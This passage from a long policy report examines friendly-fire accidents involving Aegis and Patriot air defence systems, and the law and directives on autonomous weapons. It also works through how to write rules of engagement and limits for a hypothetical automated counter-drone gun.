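| Training and staffing | Rote drills; often junior crews | Several qualified sailors help to identify a track, even when the software can do it |
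| Attitude to the machine | Trust it | Expect parts of it to fail |

Montgomery, a Navy commander, says that Aegis and Patriot grew out of projects that the Pentagon considered merging in the late 1960s. Before a deployment, an Aegis crew writes "doctrine statements", if-then rules that set how the software treats a track with a given range, speed, heading or identity. The ship also has a keyed switch that disables the missile launchers. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, is mostly all or nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

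The machines differ in ways that affect how much control a crew has, and the missions differ too, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effects of doctrine and training. A Patriot crew waiting for ballistic missiles has more reason to choose automatic fire than a ship's crew on peacetime patrol among airliners.

Crews can also distrust their equipment and still fire, if their training tells them to treat an unidentified contact as an enemy. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned sailors that IFF might be malfunctioning. It also told them that if time was short and they could not get the correct reply, they must assume the contact was an enemy.

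### The Vincennes

The worst Aegis accident happened on 3 July 1988. The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The airliner climbed steadily in a commercial corridor and transmitted a civilian IFF code. According to Montgomery, the crew wrongly attributed a military code to it, got no answer when they called it on distress channels, and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. They also reported that it was descending towards the ship, although Aegis had recorded it climbing. The captain ordered missiles fired at the airliner, and all 290 people on board died.

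The Navy's investigation found that the captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to engage, and that he was directing the gun battle throughout. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was about 18 nautical miles away and had a less advanced radar, correctly decided that Flight 655 was not a threat.

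Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation, and Montgomery suggests that the passengers might have lived if the crew had relied on the machine. Both interpretations assume that the crew had the right information and failed to use it. But according to Ding, Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, to match the number the Sides had entered, and then given 4474 to a U.S. Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about 4474 would then have received correct data about a different aircraft, which really was descending.

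If that happened, the crew trusted the system but used it to query the wrong aircraft. Another explanation is that they misread the falling distance to the airliner as a falling altitude. In neither case did they reject correct information from the system. The Vincennes case does undermine the idea that leaving the decision to a senior human is enough, because the captain's judgement depended on what his crew told him. It is much weaker evidence that sailors trained to doubt their equipment will ignore it when it is right.

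### Crews or software development

Ding, writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that studies of such accidents begin too late in a system's history. The services wrote detailed requirements, contractors built the software, and operators tried it near the end of development, when changes were slow and expensive. He contrasts this explanation with two older ones, and each leads investigators to expect something different.

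Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft-carrier flight decks, expect accidents to follow from poor training and careless habits, so a better crew with the same equipment should have fewer accidents. "Normal accident" theorists expect parts of a complex, fast-moving system to interact in ways that nobody foresaw, so some accidents will happen whatever the crew does. Ding expects accidents to come from predictable flaws that the development process failed to catch or correct. On his account, better training helps only a little, and earlier contact between operators and programmers helps more.

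The Aegis display fits Ding's prediction well. It did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work this out during combat by comparing altitude readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, told Ding that he had argued for an indicator in the 1970s and lost. He recalled that Navy reviewers came for only one meeting, lasting a few hours, to discuss the written requirements. The display did lack the indicator, but the account of the argument and the meeting rests on one engineer's memory.

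Patriot also failed in 1991, when a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error had made Patriot's tracking less accurate the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it. They would probably have hurried if they had known more about how crews worked. A clear written limit on running time might also have prevented the deaths.

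It is harder to say which explanation fits the Tornado shootdown. Testers had found the misclassification problem and developers had not corrected it, as Ding would predict. But the Army had also left the problem out of its training, as someone who blames the organisation would predict. Ding doubts that a more experienced crew could have done much in one minute without a working IFF, and he may be right.

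That argument is less persuasive for the F/A-18. The false track came from a hard-to-foresee interaction between radars, which fits normal-accident theory. But on Hawley's account, the tactical director could have avoided the launch if he had known or remembered what mode his batteries were in. Procedures and training can address that problem without new software.

Official reports tend to blame crews. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes and none to RCA. Hawley, a strong critic of Army training, also told Ding that the acquisition process was the biggest obstacle to safer Patriot performance in Iraq.

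Ding's evidence that his remedy works is weaker than his evidence of the problem. His example of success is the Air Force software that planned flights for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, whose programmers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. Planning flights is a very different task from identifying a missile in a minute. Better development could remove flaws from future weapons, but crews have to use the current weapons, so their manuals and drills should cover the known flaws now.

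### The Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s from the carrier Harry S. Truman, which it was accompanying in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed the second jet.

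The Gettysburg belongs to the same class as the Vincennes, and a human again decided to fire. The Navy's investigators concluded that the commanding officer's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Janes reports that the investigators, whose findings the Navy released in December 2025, also identified a lack of integrated training opportunities. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that rushed training and equipment failures had built up over a long period before the shootdown.

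These findings support both Hawley's concern with preparation and Ding's concern with equipment, but do not show how much each factor contributed. They also show the limits of a procedure for stopping a mistaken engagement. The Navy had a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but by the time commanders realised what was happening, it was too late to use it.

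## What law and policy require armed forces to write

An army can choose to rewrite its drills after an accident, but a treaty, its ministry's policy or a promise to other governments requires it to do some writing and teaching regardless. A treaty binds the states that join it. A ministry's directive binds the ministry until someone with authority changes or waives it, and a political declaration is not legally binding. Unfortunately, the texts that name automation bias are among the least binding.

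### The law of armed conflict

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Most states have joined it, but Israel has not. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and must not attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. States commonly read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances.

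On that reading, an operator with ten seconds has to do very little. Most of the duty plausibly falls on the commander who authorised automatic mode the evening before and had time to check flight schedules, shrink the defended area or choose another mode. It is less clear whether a force breaches Article 57 by failing to prepare. If a better drill would have made a check possible but nobody wrote one, the operator may still have done everything feasible. The duty to cancel also depends on someone noticing the error, which a complacent operator may not do.

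Article 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to prevent breaches and to make sure their subordinates know their legal obligations. Under Article 82, states must have legal advisers available to help commanders apply the law and decide what to teach troops about it. Article 83 requires states to include the Conventions and the Protocol in military instruction.

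These articles concern knowledge of the law, and an operator could know the law without learning which aircraft the software mistakes for missiles. Article 82 does not require a legal adviser to understand the software, although an adviser who doesn't will struggle to judge which checks are feasible. The precautions protect only civilians, so a battery that shoots down a friendly military jet, as happened to the Tornado, does not breach them. Preventing friendly fire is therefore largely a matter for national policy.

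### What the American directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense sets out more specific duties in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). American officials deliberately left its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", vague. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the U.S. Mission to the United Nations explained that the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates.

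The requirements for interfaces are more concrete. A weapon's display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and it must give feedback on the system's status. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. On Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, such a display might have saved the pilot, but only if it had shown the mode to the tactical director at battalion headquarters as well as to the crews.

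Each service must establish doctrine, training and procedures for its weapons and review them periodically. These must give operators and commanders an understanding of what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to fool it. The Army's training before 2003, which left out Patriot's known misclassification problem, would have failed this requirement. (The first edition of the directive dates from 2012.)

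Regional commanders have a matching duty to use weapons in ways consistent with how the weapons were tested and approved and how operators were trained. Anyone drafting rules of engagement for these commanders therefore needs to know what the tests covered.

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. At the second review, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the interfaces, doctrine, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. This is a demanding test if they take it literally, because a finished manual and a completed course do not demonstrate that crews can catch the machine's errors.

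This review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target materiel rather than people. A Patriot battery guarding an airfield fits that description. The service must still provide understandable interfaces and proper training, but it certifies its own operators, and the directive does not require the three officials to ask for proof.

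The directive does not apply its strongest check on training to the type of weapon that shot down the Tornado. The need for automatic fire during a missile raid is not a reason to keep outsiders from examining how the Army trains the crews.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under a waiver, the service must still provide training, but the reviewing officials do not check that the training worked.

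The public can seldom tell how well these requirements work. A Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress should learn more, because a law described in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* requires the Defense Department to report to congressional committees every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

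The Pentagon's record with guidance weaker than a directive is not encouraging. In 2021 it set out six tenets for responsible AI in a memo. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects about the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. By February, the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The Pentagon has more than 300 military AI projects and some of the ten surveyed were at an early stage, so the survey cannot show how common the problem is.

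### The overdue update

By early December, three months after the deadline in President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new edition of the directive. An unpublished edition may exist, since the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Until the Pentagon publishes a new edition, writers outside the department have only the 2023 text to work from.

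The memorandum gives some idea of what the update might contain. The White House wants to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also wants AI to be controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system could meet that definition even if its operators rarely notice when it needs correcting.

The White House also ordered a training curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of AI within 120 days, and told national security agencies to review their AI guidance every year. The orders bind the executive branch, but the memorandum expressly creates no right enforceable in court. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, point out that the memorandum puts accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with external regulators.

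U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the directive's new edition would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. He also doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. The Pentagon could loosen the directive considerably. In January the defense secretary told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which Arms Control Today took to imply that earlier restraints were being reassessed. If the law were the only limit left, forces would still have to protect civilians, but the treaty articles above would not require a readable display or a certified operator.

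### Why the definitions matter

People argue about the definition of an autonomous weapon partly because it determines which duties apply. Under the American directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A weapon that chooses targets itself is autonomous and may need the senior review.

A Just Security article describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a formation of tanks it spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected. According to the article, the Pentagon has not clearly set how broad a group may be. Under its directive, a group cannot be a general class of targets or a specific type, such as a particular model of tank. An order to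 attack any tank of that model in an area would therefore make the swarm autonomous, but this limit does not settle the case of the scattered formation.

Written procedures can also determine whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous. The directive puts some homing munitions in that category if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. With a poor procedure, the same munition could find and attack something nobody selected.

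Whether a weapon needs senior review also depends on how the service intends to use it. Anduril, an American defence company, makes Altius drones that can carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. A weapon that a service intends to use only in this way needs no senior review. The service can therefore avoid an outside check on its doctrine and training by writing doctrine that requires an operator to make that decision, even if the operator approves whatever appears on the screen. If commanders later want to use the weapon autonomously, they need specific approval unless that use is also exempt.

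The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover a decision-support system that sends a list of recommended targets to a headquarters. In that case, the directive would not entitle the system's users to an understandable interface or to training in the system's limits, even though they may be the only people who check the targets.

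### What the UN experts agreed

International talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 a group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) adopted by consensus elements for a possible instrument. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the group did not decide the instrument's legal nature. This section describes provisions from an earlier draft, the group's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, and the September wording may differ.

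The draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to make sure that the use of lethal autonomous weapons complies with international law. It then lists what states should or must do.

| Subject | What the draft asks of states | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Provide understandable human-machine interfaces | should |
| Guidance | Provide instructions such as policies, doctrine and procedures | should |
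| Training | Teach personnel the guidance and the limits of the weapon's autonomous functions | should |
| Automation bias | Prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible" | should |
| Accountability | Hold individuals accountable through a responsible human chain of command | must |
| Violations | Prevent and suppress violations of international law | must |
| Incidents | Investigate, report and act on possible violations | must |

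The table uses "must", which expresses an obligation, mainly for accountability and the response to violations, where states already have duties under existing law. It uses "should", which expresses a recommendation that a state can decline, for the measures that might stop an operator from making the mistake.

Whether a provision binds states depends on the document's status as well as the verb. In a treaty, "must" creates a legal duty for the states that join, but in a political declaration it is only a promise, unless it repeats an existing duty. "Should" is a recommendation even in a treaty. If states turned the draft into a binding protocol without changing its verbs, they would still have no clear duty to train anyone to resist automation bias.

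The draft recommends restricting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. A commander can put these limits in an order, and a crew can tell whether it has exceeded them. But the draft names no particular measure against automation bias.

The draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. Patriot seems to fit in automatic mode but does not in semiautomatic mode, because an operator fires. The draft also excludes decision-support systems. Its passage on automation bias therefore does not cover people who approve a machine's recommendations all day, who are among those most exposed to that bias.

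### Two more years

At the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026, states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument. The experts are also to recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

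Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. This favours the weakest terms that all parties will accept, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV.

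The talks are therefore unlikely to give armed forces new legal duties before 2028, and may not even then, but forces need not wait for them. The American directive already requires understandable interfaces, written guidance and training for autonomous weapons, so the United States could accept most of the draft's recommendations on these subjects with little change to its policy. It would have to add something on automation bias, a term the directive does not use.

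### The Political Declaration and national models

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration is expressly non-binding. Under it, people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limitations and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons.

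Britain's requirements are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, an internal rulebook that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, including software that only advises, whereas the Pentagon's directive applies to weapons, based on how much they do without an operator. A British staff officer using a program that recommends targets is therefore more likely than an American one to have a policy that applies to it. But a policy written for AI could miss an older air defence weapon that runs on fixed rules, even though its crew may over-trust it just as much.

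Australia described its approach, the System of Control, in a 2019 paper to the UN experts. The paper sets out existing controls over a weapon's life, from design, legal review and testing through training and rules of engagement to evaluation after use, and creates no new duties. Australia argues that people control a weapon through all of these steps together, so control does not depend on someone watching a screen at the moment of firing.

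A sequence of controls fits the evidence on human supervision better than a rule that simply requires a person in the loop, but it helps only if each control catches errors that the others miss. The Patriot missile system had testing, doctrine, training and rules of engagement in 2003, but the doctrine, training and rules did not deal with the problem that testing had found.

### What would count as adequate

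None of these texts sets a standard that a crew must reach. The American directive calls for "adequate" training, "periodic" reviews and "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended. It also calls for the services to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but gives no figure. The UN draft recommends "appropriate" guidance and training, which leaves each state to judge whether its own are appropriate.

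There are good reasons not to put numerical standards in a treaty or a ministry's directive. A ship's crew operating among airliners needs a different standard from a battery facing a missile raid, and a software update could make either outdated. The services are better placed to set a standard for each weapon, but the directive does not require them to state one that an outsider could check.

Suppose two units each put their operators through 20 simulated engagements. In one unit, the software labels every track correctly, and an operator passes by responding quickly. In the other, it labels five tracks wrongly, and an operator must catch at least four of those errors to pass. Both units can certify that their operators completed the training, but only the second has any evidence that its operators can tell when the software is wrong.

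## Writing rules of engagement for automated functions

Treaties and directives leave the services to set the standard for a particular weapon, and rules of engagement are the quickest way to set part of it. Because actual rules are usually classified, the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides a public menu of model rules that any country can adapt. The later *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* serves the same purpose. The Sanremo menu covers subjects from warning shots to satellites but has no rule on when a weapon may fire by itself, so drafters have to build one from its other rules.

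### How the rules give permission

Each model rule is a one-sentence permission or prohibition, with the word "SPECIFY" wherever the drafter must add a range, an area or a type of weapon. If no rule covers an action, commanders must assume they may not take it, except in self-defence. Cole and colleagues keep tactical instructions out of the rules. A rule can therefore state who may authorise automatic fire, but the order in which a crew sets the switches belongs in an operating procedure.

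Self-defence rules depend on the terms "hostile act" and "hostile intent". A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack. Anyone who infers it must reasonably believe, based on all the facts known at the time, that the other side can attack and intends to. Cole and colleagues list some signs of hostile intent, such as aiming a weapon, closing within range or ignoring a warning, but caution that no checklist can determine whether it exists.

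The Joint Chiefs of Staff state in the American standing rules that unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units. Some other countries let a senior commander restrict that right. Where nobody can restrict it, a limit on the mission may do little to restrain an automated weapon. The crew that shot down the Tornado was acting in self-defence. Unless a rule sets out how much evidence self-defence requires, one mislabelled target can release a crew from every other limit.

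Positive identification means having enough evidence that an object is something the rules allow the crew to attack. The Sanremo menu of model rules lets a commander decide how much evidence is enough. One rule requires a person to see the target, and another requires a set number or combination of means of identification, from a list that includes identification friend or foe (IFF), thermal imaging, intercepted signals and the track's origin and behaviour. A commander can also bar crews from identifying targets using information from a named source, and a drafter could name the weapon's own classifier as a barred source.

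Counting the means is not enough, because they may share the same error. Suppose that software labels one friendly drone in 20 as hostile, and that a camera check wrongly confirms one in 20 of those mistakes. If the errors are unrelated, both fail together for one friendly drone in 400. But if the second check is the same radar track that the software used, it will usually repeat the mistake, and the error rate stays close to one in 20. (Both rates are invented.)

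A senior commander can also hold back a permission. Cole and colleagues call such a rule "retained". It takes effect only when the named commander activates it, perhaps for a single case, a period or an area. Retention works well for the choice of automatic mode, which a commander usually makes before anything appears on the radar, but it works badly for individual shots, as the Air Force found in 2003 when it made Patriot batteries request permission for each one.

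### Hold, tight and free

Air defence crews also work under a weapons control status. In American usage, a crew under "hold" may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "tight" it may fire at objects identified as hostile, and under "free" at anything not identified as friendly. These orders are based on the assumption that the crew identifies objects, so what each order permits changes when the software does this in an automatic mode.

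| Status | What it permits in automatic mode | What the order should add |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Possibly fire at anything labelled an incoming missile, as self-defence | Automatic mode off, unless a named commander authorises it against a stated threat |
| Tight | Fire at whatever the software labels hostile | Evidence from a source other than the label |
| Free | Fire at anything that sends no friendly reply, including an aircraft with a broken transponder | An area with no friendly or civil traffic, and a time limit |

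Suppose the software sorts a day's 200 tracks into 150 friendly, 40 unknown and 10 hostile. Moving from weapons tight to weapons free raises the number of tracks the weapon may engage from 10 to 50. A crew that identified targets itself would probably still hesitate over an odd track among the 40 unknowns, but an automatic weapon will fire at any unknown track that comes within range.

The status is an order to people, and the mode is a setting on the machine. On a system where crews set them separately, a change to one can leave the other unchanged. A crew ordered to "hold" might take its hands off the firing switch but leave the launchers in automatic. According to Hawley, a similar mismatch between an order and a mode led to the F/A-18 pilot's death. A commander can reduce the risk by always giving the status and mode together, for example "tight, semiautomatic".

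### From a sentence to a setting

A person applying the rule "You may fire on a drone if you judge it hostile" can remember that engineers are using a drone to survey the runway today, or phone someone to ask. Software needs conditions that its sensors can measure, so a programmer might define a hostile drone as a small object that flies below 500 metres, heads for the runway and sends no friendly reply. The engineers' drone would also meet that definition if its transponder failed on the way back.

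The programmer also has to express uncertainty as a numerical threshold. A person who is 60% sure can wait and look again, but software set to fire at 60% confidence treats 61% and 99% alike. A rule can reduce this problem by requiring the software to refer tracks in a middle band of confidence to the operator, although that helps only if the operator has other evidence to consult.

Some signs of hostile intent don't apply to small drones. Cole and colleagues allow crews to treat a failure to answer warnings as evidence of intent. That is reasonable for a piloted aircraft, although the silence of Iran Air Flight 655 helped mislead the crew of the USS Vincennes. A small drone usually can't receive a radio call, so its silence is not evidence of hostile intent. Software that treated silence as such evidence would rate nearly every drone as more hostile.

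Cherry and Johnson (2021), in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, are less worried. The two American officers, who teach international law, compare an autonomous system with a platoon of Marines. Both have some freedom in how they carry out a mission, within limits set beforehand. The Marines have the law, their rules of engagement and standing procedures, while the machine may have geographic restrictions and a trigger that hands control back to a person. Cherry and Johnson conclude that existing law and responsible practice give commanders enough control.

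The comparison works for a limit such as an area, which software may stay within more reliably than tired Marines would. It works less well when something happens that the drafter did not foresee, because the machine has only its settings, while the platoon also knows its commander's intent. Under the definition that Cherry and Johnson quote, that intent should guide subordinates even when an operation does not go to plan.

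Meaning is also lost because operations staff and a lawyer draft the rule, but a technician or the manufacturer enters the settings. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a guide for American military lawyers, tells them to learn what weapons can and cannot do, and tells lawyers and operators to "speak the same language". The lawyers who review a new weapon may also recommend rules of engagement for it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. A restriction they recommend has no effect unless the settings include it.

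One remedy is to translate the settings back into a sentence and show it to the commander: "The weapon will fire at any small object that flies low towards the runway and sends no friendly reply." A commander who signed the original rule might refuse to sign this version. The staff can then run recordings of ordinary friendly traffic through the settings and count how many aircraft the weapon would have shot at.

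Even clerical errors become more dangerous when rules are automated. In one model message, Cole and colleagues announce approval of rule 20C in the opening paragraph but then give rule 20D as the newly approved rule. A staff officer would notice the mismatch and ask about it, but a technician working from the number in the opening paragraph would load the wrong permission.

### Limits a commander can write

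In *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argues that rules of engagement suit military AI because they are concrete and easy to change. He suggests using them to set the zone where operators may use a system, the tasks they may use it for, the form of human control, time checks, the targets to engage or leave alone, and the events operators must report to a superior. The UN draft recommends some similar limits.

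Commanders have long had to write limits for weapons that complete an attack without further human control. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces American weapons with autonomous functions back to a homing torpedo of the Second World War. Naval mines can explode when preset conditions are met, and model rules in the Sanremo menu, by Cole and colleagues, confine armed mines to areas and circumstances that the commander specifies. Separate rules cover controlled mines, which are harmless until someone activates them. The menu also forbids artillery fire whose impact nobody can observe, unless a rule specifically allows it. Drafters could likewise forbid automatic fire until a named commander permits a particular mode.

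A limit on target types works best if it describes something the sensors can detect. "Small uncrewed aircraft" is better than "hostile drones", because no sensor detects hostility. A limit on area is the easiest for software to apply, but a drafter has to consider where missed rounds and wreckage will land as well as where the target is.

A time limit on automatic mode means that someone must decide again whether to leave it on. Without one, automatic mode authorised for a night raid may still be on the next morning, when friendly flights resume and most of the software's alarms are likely to be false. A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage from a repeated error, since a fault that mislabels one aircraft may mislabel the rest of its formation. However, an enemy who learns the cap can use it up with cheap decoys.

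The conditions that end permission are the hardest to write, because a person or machine has to notice when they are met. If automatic fire must stop when a friendly aircraft approaches, the rule has to name who will tell the crew. A machine can detect a lost radio link by itself, but an enemy can cause the loss by jamming. The rule should state which mode the weapon falls back to when the link is lost, so that jamming does not switch off the defence.

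Clear limits also help investigators. The 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an unintended engagement partly by whether collateral damage was consistent with the rules of engagement. Vague rules make it harder to establish afterwards that anything went wrong.

### A rule for a counter-drone gun

Suppose an air base has a radar-guided gun for shooting down small drones, with semiautomatic and automatic modes like Patriot's. Helicopters, transport aircraft and the base's own inspection drones use the same airspace, and there is a village to the east. A staff officer drafts this rule:

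> Operators may engage any drone that the system classifies as hostile and that threatens the base. They may use automatic mode when the threat is high. They will supervise the system at all times and stop any engagement they judge to be mistaken.

The draft treats the machine's label as evidence, leaves open who decides that the threat is high, and sets no limit on how long the permission lasts. The operator must catch mistakes but has nothing to check the label against. The draft still looks careful because it keeps a person in charge.

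A better rule has to start from how long a check takes. Suppose the radar detects a drone at 3,000 metres, the gun must fire before it is 500 metres away, and the drone flies at 30 metres per second:

(3,000 − 500) ÷ 30 ≈ 83 seconds

If an operator needs 35 seconds to look at a drone through the camera and call air traffic control, they can check two drones that arrive together but not three. These figures are invented. A real base would have to time its own crews. This limit gives the staff a reason to allow automatic mode when three or more drones approach at once.

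| Revised rule | Reason for the change |
|---|---|
| The crew will use semiautomatic mode unless the base defence commander authorises automatic mode. | Under the first draft, anyone could decide that the threat was high. Now one named person decides, and a person fires unless that commander has acted. |
| The commander may authorise automatic mode only if three or more drones are approaching together and air traffic control confirms that the area is clear. Permission lasts 20 minutes. | The operator cannot check three drones in time, so someone checks the airspace beforehand. The time limit forces a new decision after the raid. |
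| The gun may engage only small uncrewed aircraft below 300 metres and within 3 kilometres. It may not fire towards the village. | "Threatens the base" could describe a helicopter coming in to land. Software can apply the new limits, and a crew can tell if the gun has broken them. |
| In semiautomatic mode, the operator may fire at a drone labelled hostile only if the camera or an observation post supports the label and air traffic control knows of no friendly flight there. | The label is no longer enough. The radar track does not count as support, because the software has already used it. |
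| After six automatic engagements, the gun returns to semiautomatic mode until the commander renews permission. | If the software is making the same mistake repeatedly, the cap limits the harm. |
| The gun also returns to semiautomatic mode if a friendly or civil aircraft comes within 10 kilometres, or if the crew loses contact with air traffic control. | A helicopter flying at 60 metres per second needs about two minutes to get from 10 kilometres to 3, which leaves time to change mode. Jamming the radio does not switch off the gun. |
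| The crew may always act in self-defence, but the label alone does not show hostile intent. If there is no time for other checks, it is enough that a person sees the drone diving at people or aircraft. | Without this clause, a wrong label could cancel the other limits. The crew can still stop a drone in its last few seconds of flight. |

The new version is much longer than the old one, and too long to read during a raid. Cole and colleagues recommend short cards that summarise the main rules for individuals, and note that cards do not replace training. The gun crew's card could leave out most of the commander's conditions, but it would still need to state the evidence required to fire, the events that end automatic mode and the self-defence clause.

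The revised rule also carries some risk, because in automatic mode the gun still fires on the software's label alone, and air traffic control may not know about every friendly drone. The commander accepts that risk for 20 minutes because otherwise some of the raid would get through.

### Detailed limits and broad standards

A critic of the revised rule could object that its numbers will soon be wrong. If the enemy switches to drones that fly at 60 metres per second, the crew has about 42 seconds, enough to check only one. If two arrive together, the rule still forbids automatic mode, and the second may hit a parked aircraft while the operator is checking the first. At 120 metres per second there is no time for even one full check. The first draft would have let the crew respond at once.

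Broad standards are also well established. One is the test for hostile intent, which Cole and colleagues had sound reasons for not reducing to a checklist. People can apply a standard to situations that its drafters did not imagine.

A broad standard such as "if you judge it hostile" depends on someone exercising judgement. If an operator defers to the machine, as most participants did in the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, the standard becomes "if the software labels it hostile". The operator is then following a detailed rule that no commander wrote or approved.

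Standards are also better for judging a decision afterwards than for preventing a bad one. The Navy could call the Gettysburg captain's decision to fire unreasonable only after his ship had shot down a friendly jet. A gun's log can show on the same day whether the gun broke a detailed limit, such as by firing beyond 3 kilometres or after its permission had expired, but no log can show whether an operator exercised judgement.

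*Navigating the Minefield* (2025), a paper by a U.S. Army War College fellow, recommends clearly defining meaningful human control and changing existing rules of engagement. The definition might help diplomats and weapons reviewers, but the rule changes are more likely to help a crew, because a crew can tell whether a time limit, such as 20 minutes, has passed more easily than whether its control is meaningful.

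The rules should probably set detailed limits for starting an automatic engagement and a broad standard for stopping one. Permission to fire would depend on the listed conditions, but anyone on the crew could stop the gun because something looked wrong, without having to prove it. The risk is that a crew that has seen many false alarms may stop the gun when it is firing at a real threat, and a missed drone can kill people. The evidence for this arrangement is indirect, since it comes from accidents and from experiments on students and online volunteers, not from crews who have fought the same simulated raid under both kinds of rule.

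Drafters can make detailed limits easier to adapt by recording the reason beside each number. A commander who knows that "three or more" was based on a 35-second check and a drone speed of 30 metres per second can recalculate it when faster drones appear. The rule should also name someone who can change the number at any hour.

Vestner rightly counts this flexibility as an advantage of rules of engagement, but it also lets a commander change a limit to a value that nobody has tested. The commander can extend the gun's area from 3 kilometres to 5 with one message, even if the camera cannot tell a drone from a bird at that distance. The rule should state how far the commander may adjust each limit, based on the tests, and require new tests for any change beyond that.

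## Operating procedures at the weapon console

The revised rule for the counter-drone gun states what evidence the crew needs before firing. It does not settle who looks through the camera, who calls air traffic control or what happens when the two disagree, so an operating procedure has to. Suppose that two people run the gun, an operator at the screen and a crew leader beside them, and follow them through a night watch. (Their drills and timings are invented, like the gun.)

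### Start-up and choice of mode

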